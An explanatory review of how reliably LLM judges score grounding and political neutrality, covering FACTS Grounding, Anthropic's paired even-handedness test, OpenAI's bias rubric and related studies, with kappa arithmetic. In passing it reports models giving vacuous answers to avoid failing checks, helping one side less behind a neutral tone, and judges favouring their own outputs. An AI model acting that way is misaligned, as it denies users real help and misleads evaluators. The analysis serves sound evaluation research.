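In *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*, Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2025) used Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judges for the first version of the benchmark. They tried seven prompt templates with each judge and compared the verdicts with human labels on about 400 answers, of which roughly one in seven was ungrounded.

With one of the simplest templates, the judge had to decide whether the response as a whole was accurate according to the evidence. GPT-4o agreed with the human labels 85% of the time but accepted 94% of the ungrounded answers. With another template, the judge had to label each sentence as supported, unsupported, contradictory or not needing support, and quote the passage that supported or contradicted it. GPT-4o then accepted only 32% of the ungrounded answers, but its raw agreement fell to 81% because it also rejected 17%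 of the grounded ones. When a double-check was added to this template, GPT-4o accepted only 18% of the ungrounded answers but rejected 39% of the grounded ones.

Jacovi and colleagues therefore ignored raw agreement and chose the template with the highest macro-F1 for each judge. F1 combines the share of the judge's flags that are correct with the share of cases needing a flag that the judge finds. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for grounded and ungrounded answers, so the rarer kind counts as much as the common one. The sentence-by-sentence template scored highest for GPT-4o and Gemini, and a different one scored highest for Claude. All three judges scored about 70 out of 100.

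Cheng and colleagues repeated the exercise for the current version with 320 new human-rated answers, newer models and a slightly revised prompt. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 came out on top, both with a macro-F1 of about 65. The published precision and recall are exact enough to recover the underlying counts and calculate kappa:

| Judge | Ungrounded answers caught (of 68) | Grounded answers rejected (of 252) | Raw agreement | Kappa |
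|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, revised prompt | 46 | 69 | 71.6% | 0.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, revised prompt | 33 | 42 | 75.9% | 0.31 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, original prompt | 10 | 3 | 80.9% | 0.19 |
| A judge that accepts everything | 0 | 0 | 78.8% | 0 |

Gemini 1.5 Pro had the highest raw agreement of the combinations tested, although it missed 58 of the 68 ungrounded answers. The two judges now in use are better, but a kappa of about 0.3 is low for a benchmark that ranks models to a tenth of a point. GPT-5 labelled 115 answers ungrounded, but the human labels matched for only 46 of them. Some of the other 69 may be human mistakes, because an unsupported detail in a long answer is easy to overlook, but the validation counts them all as judge errors.

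If these error rates held on the leaderboard, a model whose answers were all perfectly grounded would score about 78%, and one whose answers all contained an ungrounded claim would score about 42%. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best grounding score in the December 2025 results, 74.2%. By March 2026, GPT-5.2 led with 76.17%, according to the newsletter The Aggregate Digest. Both scores are close to 78%, so the benchmark may have little room left to separate the best models. The estimate is rough, though. OpenAI's o3 scored 36.2%, below the supposed minimum, so either the judges' error rates vary from model to model or many of o3's answers failed the check on whether they addressed the request.

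Newer models don't always score higher on grounding. Gemini 3 Pro led the suite overall, but its grounding score of 69.0% was lower than its predecessor's, and GPT-5.1 scored 50.0% against GPT-5's 69.6%. The best model in the first version of the benchmark scored 83.6% on the same items, but the judges and their prompt have since changed, so the lower scores don't mean that models have become worse.

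### Self-preference and strictness

FACTS Grounding uses judges from different developers to reduce the effect of self-preference. Jacovi and colleagues found that models generally rated their own outputs higher than those of other models, by an average of 3.23%.

The published scores allow a rough check for self-preference, since all three judges were also among the models tested. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored its own answers 4.0 points higher than the average it gave the other two models, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored its own 2.1 points higher, and GPT-4o scored its own 0.1 points lower. On average, the judges scored their own answers 2.0 points higher. Differences in quality and strictness among the three cancel out of that average, because each model was scored once by itself and once by each of the other two. The margins of error on the individual scores are 2 to 3 points, so the differences between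 the judges may be noise.

The judges' strictness mattered far more. Gemini 1.5 Pro accepted 89% of these same three models' answers, while GPT-4o accepted only 74%. This does little harm to a ranking, since the same judges score every model, but a developer can't take an absolute score of 80% to mean that four in five answers are grounded.

Cheng and colleagues give no new estimate of self-preference for Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5. Google and OpenAI models took the top four places for grounding in their results, which might suggest self-preference, but OpenAI models also took the bottom two.

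### Answers that say almost nothing

A model can avoid ungrounded claims by making hardly any claims. Jacovi and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for the main reasons a company's revenue fell in the third quarter. The model replies that the company faced challenges that quarter that affected its revenue. The reply is fully grounded but useless. All-or-nothing grading rewards such answers because each further claim could make the whole answer fail. An assistant can similarly look neutral by avoiding the substance of a contested question.

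The check on whether an answer addresses the request is meant to close this loophole. In the first version, an answer was ineligible only if all three judges agreed that it failed to address the request. Disqualifying these answers lowered models' scores by 1–5% and moved Gemini 1.5 Flash from first place to second.

The judges were poor at this task. On a separate set of 450 labelled answers, Claude 3.5 Sonnet missed 63% of the ineligible ones, Gemini 1.5 Pro 74% and GPT-4o 81%. The published table doesn't name its two classes, so this reading is an inference. The opposite reading would mean that the judges disqualified most answers, which they did not do on the leaderboard. All three judges had to agree to disqualify an answer, so the panel could have caught at most 19% of the ineligible answers in this set. Jacovi and colleagues required unanimity to filter out only the worst answers and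 keep the benchmark focused on grounding.

They also tested whether the judge should see the document when deciding if an answer is adequate. All three judges missed more ineligible answers with the document than without it, so the benchmark showed them only the request. This makes restraint hard to judge. Suppose Ana asks what a stand at the fair costs and the assistant replies that the invitation doesn't give a price. A judge that sees only the request can't tell whether the price is missing, which would make the reply correct, or whether the assistant is evading the question.

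### Agreement on faithfulness

Researchers often call the grounding of a summary or answer its faithfulness. *MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 39 models for German public administration, measured how far judges agree with one another about faithfulness. Staff in public administration might ask a model about a regulation and need an answer that comes from the text. A judge, GPT-4o Mini, extracts every claim from an answer and checks whether each one can be inferred from the supplied passage. The score is the share of claims that pass.

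To test the judge, GPT-4o Mini, the researchers had Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Large 3 grade the same 200 answers. Krippendorff's alpha among the three judges was 0.51 for faithfulness, below the conventional minimum of 0.67. Noise explains little of this disagreement, because the scores for one answer varied more than twice as much between judges as between repeated runs of GPT-4o Mini. The judges' rankings of the answers also correlated at only 0.55, so they disagreed about which answers were more faithful as well as how strictly to grade.

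Dalerci and colleagues read the answers that divided the judges most and found the same split as over the safety tests in Ana's invitation. GPT-4o Mini marked an answer down unless the passage stated the causal link explicitly, even when the answer matched the reference answer exactly. Llama accepted answers that followed from the passage's meaning. The researchers argue that the stricter judge may serve public administration better. That is a reasonable policy, but it is a decision about what faithfulness should mean, and developers who pick a judge without looking at such cases make that decision without realizing it.

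The test showed no statistically significant self-preference, but it included only 40 answers from each judge's own model, so it could easily have missed an effect of two or three points like the one in FACTS Grounding.

MÖVE did not compare the judges with people on faithfulness. Dalerci and colleagues cite earlier work in which human raters reached an alpha of 0.4–0.7 on similar tasks, and suggest that much of the disagreement comes from the task itself.

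In *Judge's Verdict*, Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025) did compare judges with people, on a much larger scale. They tested 54 judges on 1,994 answers, each of which three trained annotators had scored as 0, 0.5 or 1. The annotators agreed with one another at an average kappa of 0.801. The best judge, Mixtral 8x22B, reached 0.813, and 27 of the 54 judges agreed with the annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with one another, or better. GPT-4o Mini, at 0.709, was not among them.

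These figures are weaker evidence about grounding than they seem, because the judges and annotators compared each answer with a reference answer, not with the source. Some of the answers came from models that had received no documents. If such a model produced the right answer from its training, it could get full marks, while a model that faithfully repeated an outdated document would get zero.

MÖVE includes both kinds of check, and its judges agreed more when they had a reference answer. Alpha was 0.68 for the correctness of short answers, compared with 0.51 for faithfulness to the passage. The reference answer helped less with summaries, where alpha for correctness was 0.55. Dalerci and colleagues suggest that judges have more freedom to decide what counts as an accurate account of a long text.

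### Who said what in a discussion

Summaries of discussions are harder to check than answers about a document, because a claim can be wrong about who said something or how firmly they meant it. Suppose Ben says, in a chat about a launch date, that the tests might not be finished by April. A summary could report that Ana said so, that Ben wants to launch in May, or that the team has chosen May. All three claims are ungrounded, although each uses words and topics from the chat.

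Sood, Gardiner and Condell (2026), in *Token Distribution versus Data Volume*, tested a judge on minutes from 30 meetings, including design meetings, academic discussions and parliamentary sessions. The judge, Qwen2.5 72B, split the minutes into single facts and checked whether the transcript supported each one. Two annotators then labelled 213 of these facts, using guidelines for cases where raters would otherwise disagree. A fact had to be right about the speaker as well as the content, and a proposal did not count as a decision. "Exactly 25 euros" was unsupported if the speaker had said "around 25 euros", but a vaguer version of a precise figure was acceptable.

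With these rules, the annotators agreed at a kappa of 0.80. This suggests that written rules for treating inferences can considerably reduce the disagreement Dalerci and colleagues attribute to the task, although the two studies used different material. The judge agreed with the annotators at only 0.62 and 0.57. Agreement rose to 0.76 and 0.71 when the judge had to check whether the minutes contained a fact from a human-written version, which is again a comparison of two short texts.

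In 32 of the 34 cases where both annotators agreed with each other but not with the judge, the judge had accepted an unsupported fact. Sood and colleagues therefore treat its scores as upper bounds. They argue that comparisons between systems are unaffected because the same judge marks all of them, but this holds only if the judge is equally lenient towards every system. Its leniency could differ between a system that mostly invents names and one that mostly reports proposals as decisions.

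*DIAL-SUMMER* (Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues, 2026) tested which errors judges detect. Annotators marked the errors in summaries of 192 conversations, and four judges then checked for one kind of error at a time. The scores below are balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on summaries with the error and on summaries without it, so guessing would give 50%.

| Error in the summary | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen2.5 32B |
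|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names the wrong speaker | 70.8% | 72.9% | 69.7% | 58.7% |
| Reports something nobody said | 62.8% | 64.7% | 62.4% | 50.0% |
| Changes the meaning of what someone said | 55.0% | 51.6% | 51.9% | 47.8% |
| Presents a speaker's claim as a fact | 78.0% | 56.8% | 52.0% | 57.4% |

All four judges performed close to chance at detecting changes of meaning. These include exaggerations and questions reported as statements, as when a summary turns Ana's question about the 14th into a promise that the results would be ready by then. Ramnath and colleagues suspect that the judges tolerate such changes more than their annotators, who applied a fairly strict standard. Even so, these are the errors that matter most when a team relies on a summary to remember what it agreed.

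Each conversation was between one person and one AI assistant, so a judge checking who said something had only two speakers to choose from. Group chats have more speakers, whose views may be similar, so judges would probably be less accurate about attribution there. The judges tested also date from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may do better.

Judges sometimes do better than people on this task. *Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback* (2025) compares a GPT-4o judge with human annotators on 522 customer-support cases, using an expert auditor's labels as the correct answers. Both answered three yes-or-no questions: whether the summary covered the customer's issue, captured what the support agent had promised, and was true to the conversation. The judge beat the annotators' majority vote on almost every measure. A support call is a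 favourable case, since it has two speakers with fixed roles and usually one problem to solve.

Tightening a lenient judge's rubric can make the judge reject good answers. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) describes several revisions of a checklist for judging summaries of conversations. One revision sharpened a check to catch claims that participants had jointly concluded something only one of them had expressed, which is close to the assistant's mistake about May. A revision that tightened the wording of several checks, among other things to stop summaries from presenting one side of a speaker's mixed view as the whole, reduced the pass rate for consistent summaries from 78.4% to 54.9%. Developers who tighten a rubric to catch false agreement therefore need to test it on good summaries as well as bad ones.

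## Neutrality judged by comparing paired answers

A judge of neutrality often can't tell from a single answer whether an assistant is biased and, unlike a judge of grounding, has no document to check the answer against. If a user asks for a persuasive essay in favour of stricter gun laws, a good answer is one-sided because the user asked for one side. Bias shows only if the assistant writes a weaker essay, or none, for someone who wants the opposite case.

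Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) automates this comparison. A model receives two requests on the same contested topic from opposing political sides, such as one about Democratic healthcare policy and one about Republican healthcare policy, and an LLM judge compares the two answers. Neutrality here means serving both sides equally well. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* instead scores each answer by itself.

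### From two answers to a percentage

The test has 1,350 pairs of prompts, one for each combination of 150 topics and nine types of task. According to Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, the documentation for the code, the topics come from 60 areas of US politics, such as abortion, police reform and education policy. The tasks include persuasive essays, questions about what research supports a position, and funny stories that argue for one.

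Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged the answers on three criteria. The main one, even-handedness, is whether the two answers are similarly helpful. The judge assessed helpfulness according to the task, considering evidence and persuasiveness for an argument, and completeness, clarity and accuracy for an explanation. It also rated each answer on five-point scales for refusal and opposing perspectives. The refusal scale runs from doing exactly what the user asked to declining without offering anything else. The opposing perspectives scale runs from a confident one-sided argument to an answer so hedged that its position is hard to make out.

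For even-handedness, the judge chooses between A (the first answer is better), B (the second is better) and C (they are similarly helpful). Anthropic uses the probability that the judge assigns to C rather than the letter itself, and counts the pair as even-handed if this probability exceeds 0.5, so a pair at 0.51 counts as much as a pair at 0.99. If the judge assigns 0.45 to C, 0.35 to A and 0.20 to B, the pair fails even though C is the most likely letter. A model's score is the percentage of pairs that pass.

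The even-handedness score means little without the refusal score. *Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) includes a judge prompt that follows Anthropic's rubric and allows the assistant to decline both requests, so a model that refused everything would score as perfectly even-handed.

The refusal score also has a weakness, because Anthropic averages the refusal probabilities of the two answers in a pair. Suppose an assistant fully helps one side and refuses the other. If Anthropic averages before applying the cut-off of 0.5, as the documentation suggests, the pair's refusal probability is about 0.5, and a tiny difference determines whether the pair counts as a refusal.

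The refusal scale may also penalise restraint. Some prompts ask whether the model would support a policy. Anthropic trains Claude not to take sides on subjects such as abortion and gun control, so a well-behaved Claude might set out the main arguments instead of choosing a side. That reply fits the fourth point on the scale, which describes an assistant that doesn't do the task but offers something else useful. Anthropic counts the fourth and fifth points as refusals.

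### Scores in 2025 and 2026

In November 2025, the even-handedness scores were 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 95% for Claude Opus 4.1, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4 Maverick. The judge's own model family did not score highest, but the models ran under different conditions. The two Claude models had a system prompt (a set of standing instructions) that Anthropic had recently updated to ask for balance on political topics, while GPT-5 and Gemini had none. Anthropic acknowledges that system prompts can appreciably change the results.

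Later models score in the same range or higher. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (April 2026) reports scores of 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) reports a score of 98.3% for Mythos 5.1 without a system prompt, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5. Refusals fell from 5.1% to 2.1%. The gain in even-handedness came from requests for funny political stories and requests to convince the user of a position.

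A score of 98.3% means that about 23 of the 1,350 pairs failed, compared with about 69 for Mythos 5, so the result depends heavily on how the judge scores a small number of difficult pairs. The card identifies the judge only as a Claude grader. It also says that routine updates to the evaluation can change the scores of earlier models, so the figures from 2025 and 2026 may not be fully comparable.

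### What 92% agreement means

To check the judge, Anthropic had other models grade each tested model's answers to the same 250 prompts. On even-handedness, Sonnet 4.5 agreed 94% of the time with Opus 4.1 and 92% of the time with GPT-5. In what Anthropic calls a similar pairwise evaluation, human graders agreed with one another 85% of the time. Anthropic concludes that the models were substantially more consistent than the people.

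These figures can establish only consistency, because they measure agreement among model judges and agreement among people. A test of validity would compare the model judges with people, and Anthropic published no such figure. Two models may agree because both notice what a careful reader would notice, or because they learned from similar text, follow the same rubric and make the same mistakes.

Even as a measure of consistency, 92% is less impressive than it looks, because most pairs pass. Suppose Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 grade 100 pairs, each fails 10 of them, and they agree on 92. They must then both pass 86 pairs and both fail 6, and each must fail 4 that the other passes. When one judge finds a pair lopsided, the other confirms it only six times in ten. Two judges that each failed 10 pairs at random would agree on $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 82\%$, so

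$$\kappa = \frac{0.92 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} \approx 0.56.$$

This is close to the kappa of 0.55 that Anthropic reports for these two judges. It reports 0.76 for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1. Anthropic warns that the imbalance affects these numbers and recommends comparing them with human agreement. But human agreement also depends on the mix of pairs, and Anthropic did not publish what share of pairs the human raters passed. The table uses invented pass rates to show how much this matters.

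| Raters | Raw agreement | Pairs each rater passes | Agreement by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two judges | 92% | 90% | 82% | 0.56 |
| Two people, if few pairs are lopsided | 85% | 90% | 82% | 0.17 |
| Two people, if many pairs are lopsided | 85% | 60% | 52% | 0.69 |

The people were far less consistent than the judges if they passed as many pairs, but they could have been more consistent than Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 if their test contained more lopsided pairs.

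Anthropic also compared the overall scores that each judge gave the models. For even-handedness, Sonnet 4.5's scores correlated with Opus 4.1's at more than 0.99 and with GPT-5's at 0.86. Each correlation is based on six models, and Llama 4 scored so far below the others that it largely determines the result. A high correlation therefore shows mainly that both judges put Llama 4 last, which does little to help a developer compare two versions of one assistant.

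For opposing perspectives, the correlation between Claude and GPT-5 was 0.76. When comparing their individual verdicts on this criterion, Anthropic lowered Claude's cut-off from 0.5 to 0.1 to better match GPT-5's verdicts. An answer with a probability of 0.2 therefore counted as acknowledging the other side in the reliability check but not in the main results.

### Sounding neutral without helping

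The judges disagreed most about Llama 4. Anthropic's staff read the disputed answers by hand and described what they found in the appendix to *Measuring political bias in Claude*. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer seemed helpful and neutral but did not engage with the request, for example by saying only that the issue is complex and that people see it differently. GPT-5 also passed some pairs in which both answers helped but one had a better structure, more evidence or more developed arguments. Claude failed these pairs.

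The same thing could happen in the launch discussion. Ana asks the assistant for the best case for April and gets three reasons with dates and costs. Ben asks for the best case for May and is told that both months have advantages and that the choice depends on the team's priorities. Comparing the answers shows that the assistant made the case Ana asked for but not the one Ben asked for, even though Ben's answer looks more neutral when each is read alone.

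An answer like Ben's is neutral but empty, much like the reply in FACTS Grounding that was fully grounded because it said almost nothing. Comparing answers in pairs should expose this, but only if the judge compares their content as well as their tone.

The rubric's wording may encourage the more lenient reading. In the version that Amayuelas and colleagues publish, the judge is told to consider evidence and persuasiveness, but the three options cover only whether the assistant was more willing to help in the first dialogue, more willing in the second, or equally willing in both. A judge that follows the options closely will pass any two answers that both attempt the task, even a strong essay paired with a weak one, which a judge that gives the instructions more weight will fail.

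The way Anthropic recorded the verdicts could also explain some of the gap. OpenAI does not provide the probabilities behind GPT-5's choices, so Anthropic used the letter that GPT-5 wrote. A pair for which C is the most likely letter but has a probability below 0.5 would pass with GPT-5 and fail with Claude, even if both models assigned the same probabilities.

Claude is the better judge of neutrality as Anthropic defines it, because its reading is closer to what Anthropic says it wants to measure. This doesn't show whether people on either side of an issue would find the same pairs unfair.

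### "However" and "although"

Anthropic's criterion for opposing perspectives is whether an argument includes "however" and "although" statements and presents opposing views straightforwardly. The judge looks for sentences of this kind but doesn't count the words themselves. In November 2025, it found enough of these sentences in 46% of Opus 4.1's answers, 35% of Sonnet 4.5's, 34% of Grok 4's and 31% of Llama 4's. Anthropic first published 28% for Sonnet 4.5 and corrected the figure 11 days later.

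Llama 4 acknowledged the other side almost as often as Grok 4 did, yet it scored 30 points lower for even-handedness. A qualification can occur in a fair answer or an unfair one. For example, "Although Ben is worried about the tests, April is clearly the better month" mentions Ben's view only to dismiss it. A persuasive essay may have no qualifications because the user wanted it to be one-sided, and adding them would make it worse. The top of the scale describes an answer with no discernible position, so a higher percentage isn't always an improvement.

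Hedging is stronger evidence of bias when one side gets more of it. Anthropic's average doesn't capture this imbalance, because an assistant that hedges one answer heavily and the other not at all can get the same score as one that hedges both moderately. Amayuelas and colleagues therefore subtract one rating from the other. On the five-point scale, answers that argued against a position scored 0.43 points higher for hedging than answers that argued for it. The gap was in the same direction for all 11 models they tested and in all 16 languages, ranging from 0.18 to 0.71 points.

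The gap was widest in English and German and narrowest in Swahili and Japanese. Models may hedge more equally in Swahili and Japanese, or the judge, which used an English rubric, may have missed some hedging in those languages. Without human ratings of the hedging, both explanations remain possible.

Any such measure also depends on how many differences it counts. As Anthropic points out, models would rarely pass if "although" had to appear at the same place in both answers. If the judge checked only that the answers were about equally long, it would miss more persuasive wording in one of them. Anthropic chose a standard between these extremes, and a stricter one would have given the same models a score below 95%.

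### The same method in 16 languages

Anthropic tested mainly US politics, with one short prompt and one answer at a time. Amayuelas and colleagues applied the method more widely, to 11 models, 16 languages and 14 topics. They built their prompts from templates. One prompt asks for a news article about climate change that focuses on mitigation and supports environmental policies, and its counterpart asks for an article that opposes them.

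Gemini 3 Flash judged 12,318 pairs and found 14.5% of them uneven. On gender, immigration and climate change, only 60–75% of pairs were even-handed, compared with more than 82% on each of the other eleven topics. All 11 models did worst on these three topics. When the judge found a pair uneven, it favoured the answer supporting the position 11.5 times as often as the answer against it.

The set-up may exaggerate this imbalance. The judge always saw the supporting request first, and Amayuelas and colleagues report no test with the order reversed. In Norman and colleagues' audit, the verdicts of Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older model in the same family, depended on order, so position bias could explain part of the result. It can't easily explain all of it, because two other measures show a similar imbalance and don't depend on order. For one, the judge rated hedging in each answer separately. For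 the other, the researchers searched the answers for refusals, confirmed each one by hand, and found 2.86 times as many refusals to argue against a position as refusals to argue for it. Most of these refusals came from three models, but the four models that refused at most twice in 6,720 responses were also less even-handed on the three worst topics.

It is also unclear whether equal treatment is the right standard for every pair. Anthropic's pairs contrast two political stances. One template in *Clash of Languages*, filled in for gender, is a request for a report opposing gender equality, and a model that adds caveats to this report but not to its counterpart counts as biased. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* also mentions studies in which models that focus on factual accuracy appeared politically biased because the facts favoured one side. When the evidence is uneven, a model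 can give both sides equally strong evidence only by overstating one case or understating the other.

### Three readings of one rubric

Amayuelas and colleagues had three candidate judges grade the same 2,419 pairs before choosing Gemini 3 Flash. Gemini rated 85.9% of the pairs even-handed, GPT-5.4-mini 97.2%, and Cohere's Command A somewhere in between, so the estimated share of uneven pairs ranged from about 3% to 14%. But all three judges found the uneven pairs concentrated in the same topics and leaning in the same direction. Such a test is therefore more reliable for finding the topics on which a model is weak than for estimating how often it is biased.

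Gemini and GPT-5.4-mini had a kappa of only 0.28. Given their pass rates, they would agree by chance on $0.859 \times 0.972 + 0.141 \times 0.028 \approx 84\%$ of pairs, so this kappa corresponds to a raw agreement of about 88%. That is higher than the 85% agreement Anthropic reported between people, even though one judge found five times as many uneven pairs as the other.

GPT-5.4-mini marked about 68 pairs as failures and Gemini about 341. A kappa of 0.28 implies that Gemini also failed roughly 64 of GPT-5.4-mini's 68. GPT-5.4-mini caught only the plainest cases, but the two judges did not conflict over which side was ahead.

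In 258 pairs, Gemini rated the assistant as more helpful to the supporting side, while GPT-5.4-mini rated it as equally helpful to both. The researchers graded 12 of these pairs by hand against the rubric and agreed with Gemini's rating in 11. In some pairs, the assistant had listed the arguments against a position and then rebutted each one. In others, it had changed the question or written a balanced overview when the user wanted one side. GPT-5.4-mini accepted these answers because both answers in a pair contained substantial text, much as GPT-5 had accepted Llama's neutral but empty answers in Anthropic's test.

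Twelve pairs are too few to show that Gemini's rate is right. Even if they were a random sample, 11 out of 12 would be compatible with Gemini being right about only some 60% of the disputed pairs. About 10% of all pairs would then be uneven, instead of 14%. The researchers also graded the pairs themselves, which they describe as weaker evidence than independent human ratings.

The study did use human raters for its other measure, a statistical classifier that places a model's neutral passages between its own arguments for and against a position. Two people rated the slant of 95 English passages on a five-point scale. Their ratings matched 62% of the time and were within one point of each other 89.5% of the time. The weighted kappa, which counts larger disagreements more heavily, was 0.60. People can evidently rate political slant with moderate agreement, so a similar check of the judge would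 have been feasible.

The audit also found that one judge, Command A, apparently applied the refusal scale backwards. On that scale, 1 means full compliance and 5 means an unhelpful refusal. Gemini's and GPT-5.4-mini's ratings correlated at 0.73, but Command A's correlated with theirs at −0.35 and −0.49, so it tended to give high numbers to answers that complied. A complete reversal should have produced correlations nearer −0.73, which suggests that Command A reversed the scale only some of the time or also misapplied it in other ways.

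Command A's other ratings showed no sign that it scored refusals as compliance. Its hedging ratings correlated with the other judges' at more than 0.6, and its kappa of 0.61 with GPT-5.4-mini on even-handedness was the highest of any two judges. A developer who checked only even-handedness, the main criterion, would have chosen Command A without noticing the mistake. Checking each criterion on a few obvious refusals and successes would expose such a mistake within minutes.

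Command A also favoured its own answers. It rated them even-handed 12.9 percentage points more often than the other two judges did on average, while GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini each rated their own answers within half a point of the other judges. Some of Command A's gap may come from general leniency. Gemini found 22% of Command A's pairs uneven, so a judge that was lenient towards every model had plenty of room to rate more of these pairs even-handed.

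Gemini was the strictest judge overall, but on its own model's 222 pairs it differed from the other judges by the equivalent of a single pair. Gemini 3 Flash also came first in the main results, with 99.6% of its pairs judged even-handed. These results could mean that Gemini writes unusually balanced answers, or that it overlooks faults in its own answers that it finds in others'. Gemini gave Mistral Large 98.8%, which makes the first explanation more likely, but Amayuelas and colleagues would need people to grade the pairs to rule out the second.

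## Neutrality judged one answer at a time

Anthropic's method requires two requests that mirror each other, but most questions have no counterpart. When someone asks what role the US border plays in security and the economy, a developer may want to know whether the assistant's answer is neutral on its own. OpenAI's political bias evaluation of October 2025 grades answers one at a time.

The test has about 500 prompts, five for each of 100 topics. The topics come from the platforms of the major US parties and from cultural issues such as parenting. On each topic, the prompts range from liberal and emotionally charged, through neutral, to conservative and emotionally charged. The question about the border is a neutral prompt. In the charged conservative version, the user complains that the country is being invaded and asks why the military isn't making the border safer.

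The judge, GPT-5 thinking, checks for five kinds of political bias, which OpenAI calls axes. They also fit the launch discussion. Suppose Ana writes to the assistant, "Ben is stalling again. Why can't we just commit to April?"

| Axis | What the judge penalises | A reply to Ana that would fail |
|---|---|---|
| User invalidation | Dismissing the user's view, beyond disagreeing about facts | "Your 'deadline' is no reason to rush." |
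| User escalation | Mirroring and amplifying the user's stance | "Ben's stalling is putting the whole launch at risk." |
| Personal political expression | Presenting an opinion as the model's own | "I think April is the right choice." |
| Asymmetric coverage | Favouring one legitimate view when the user didn't ask for one side | Three reasons for April and none for May |
| Political refusal | Declining to engage without a valid reason | "I can't discuss launch dates." |

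For each axis, the judge lists the problems it finds and gives a score. It then gives the answer a final score from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. OpenAI published only a simplified version of the instructions, which leaves out how the judge combines the five axis scores.

### What a score of 0.1 means

OpenAI's older models scored 0.138 (o3) and 0.107 (GPT-4o), and its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. OpenAI calls the older models' figures worst-case scores but doesn't explain the term. Even the reference answers that OpenAI created to illustrate its standard of objectivity and guide the rubric's design did not score zero, so zero is not the score to expect from a good answer.

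There are several possible reasons. The reference answers may contain some bias, or the rubric may penalise things that a good answer needs. For example, if a charged question rests on a false claim, the assistant has to correct the claim, and a strict judge could treat this as dismissing the user's view. The judge also has instructions to penalise bias and list every relevant issue, which may make it more likely to find some. Grading errors can only raise the score of an unbiased answer, because the lowest possible score is zero. If the judge mistakenly gave 0.3 to one unbiased answer in ten and 0 to the rest, the average would be 0.03.

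OpenAI did not publish the reference answers' scores, so readers can't tell how far its models are from the standard. Suppose an old model scores 0.107 and a new one 0.075, a drop of 30%. The new model has closed 37% of the gap to the reference answers if they score 0.02, and 68% if they score 0.06. If they score 0.08, the new model does better than the answers that illustrate the standard, which might only reflect a bias in the judge.

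OpenAI also applied the method to real traffic and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. Even good answers score above zero, so this figure depends on a cut-off, which OpenAI doesn't specify. The estimate also covers every response, including recipes and code. If one response in a hundred were about politics, 0.01% of all responses would be 1% of the political ones.

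The post reports no figure for how often the judge agrees with people. OpenAI used the reference answers to check the judge's scores while refining the rubric, but this shows only that the scores match OpenAI's view of its own examples. The judge, GPT-5 thinking, was also one of the models tested, and OpenAI reports no second judge that could reveal self-preference. Such a judge can be compared with people. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) reports an F1 of 0.86 for its judge of single answers against the verdicts of an expert panel.

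A judge that grades answers one at a time can also miss that an assistant answers the same question differently for different users. For *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) ran 7,500 conversations in which scripted users revealed a randomly assigned political identity before asking the same question. Claude took a position on abortion in 35% of conversations with strongly conservative users and in almost none of the others. A judge reading each answer separately could notice that some contained an opinion, but not that those answers went mostly to one group. OpenAI's prompts vary the slant of the question but not what the assistant knows about the user.

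Timoneda also counts an answer that takes no position as a refusal, while OpenAI would count a balanced overview as a success. Both choices are reasonable, because Timoneda wants to know when assistants take sides and OpenAI wants them not to. But refusal rates from the two studies can't be compared.

Across the five versions of each topic, OpenAI found little or no bias on neutral and mildly slanted prompts and moderate bias on charged ones. Charged liberal prompts had a larger effect than charged conservative ones. A constant error in the judge would cancel out when charged prompts are compared with neutral ones, so that difference is easier to interpret than an absolute score. The difference between liberal and conservative prompts is harder to interpret because the judge may not be equally strict with both sides.

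### Where judges put the middle

Khetan and Khetan (2026), in *PoliticsBench*, tested whether judges recognise a balanced answer. Their benchmark runs models through political role-plays and scores the responses from −100 (fully right-leaning) to 100 (fully left-leaning). They chose three judges whose leanings differed in earlier tests: Grok 4.1 on the right, GPT-4.1 mini on the left and Claude 3.7 Sonnet near the centre of the group. The judges then scored three control answers, one clearly left-leaning, one clearly right-leaning and one balanced.

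| Control answer | Mean score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 50.1 | 7.8 |
| Balanced | 15.5 | 1.6 |
| Right-leaning | −62.3 | 10.6 |

The judges ordered the three answers correctly but placed the balanced one 15.5 points left of center. Their scores varied least on this answer, so they shared the error. Their agreement was high across the benchmark, with pairwise weighted kappas of 0.84–0.91, but it did not reveal that they had misplaced the middle of the scale.

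The rubric may cause much of the shift. The judges rate ten traits, five counted as liberal and five as conservative. The traits appear to form opposed pairs, such as tradition and progress, or moral certainty and nuanced pragmatism. If nuanced pragmatism counts as liberal, as the order of the list suggests, a balanced answer earns liberal points for nuance and few conservative points for moral certainty, whatever it recommends. Three judges with different politics would then make the same error because they share a rubric.

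How far left the models appear depends on where the midpoint is set. Seven of the eight averaged between 24.8 and 38.6, which seems clearly left-leaning, but they were only 9 to 23 points to the left of the balanced answer, which scored 15.5. Subtracting 15.5 from every score is a crude correction, though. The right-leaning control was 78 points from the balanced answer and the left-leaning one only 35, so the judges may stretch one side of the scale, or the right-leaning answer may simply have been more extreme. A single control of each kind isn't enough to distinguish these explanations.

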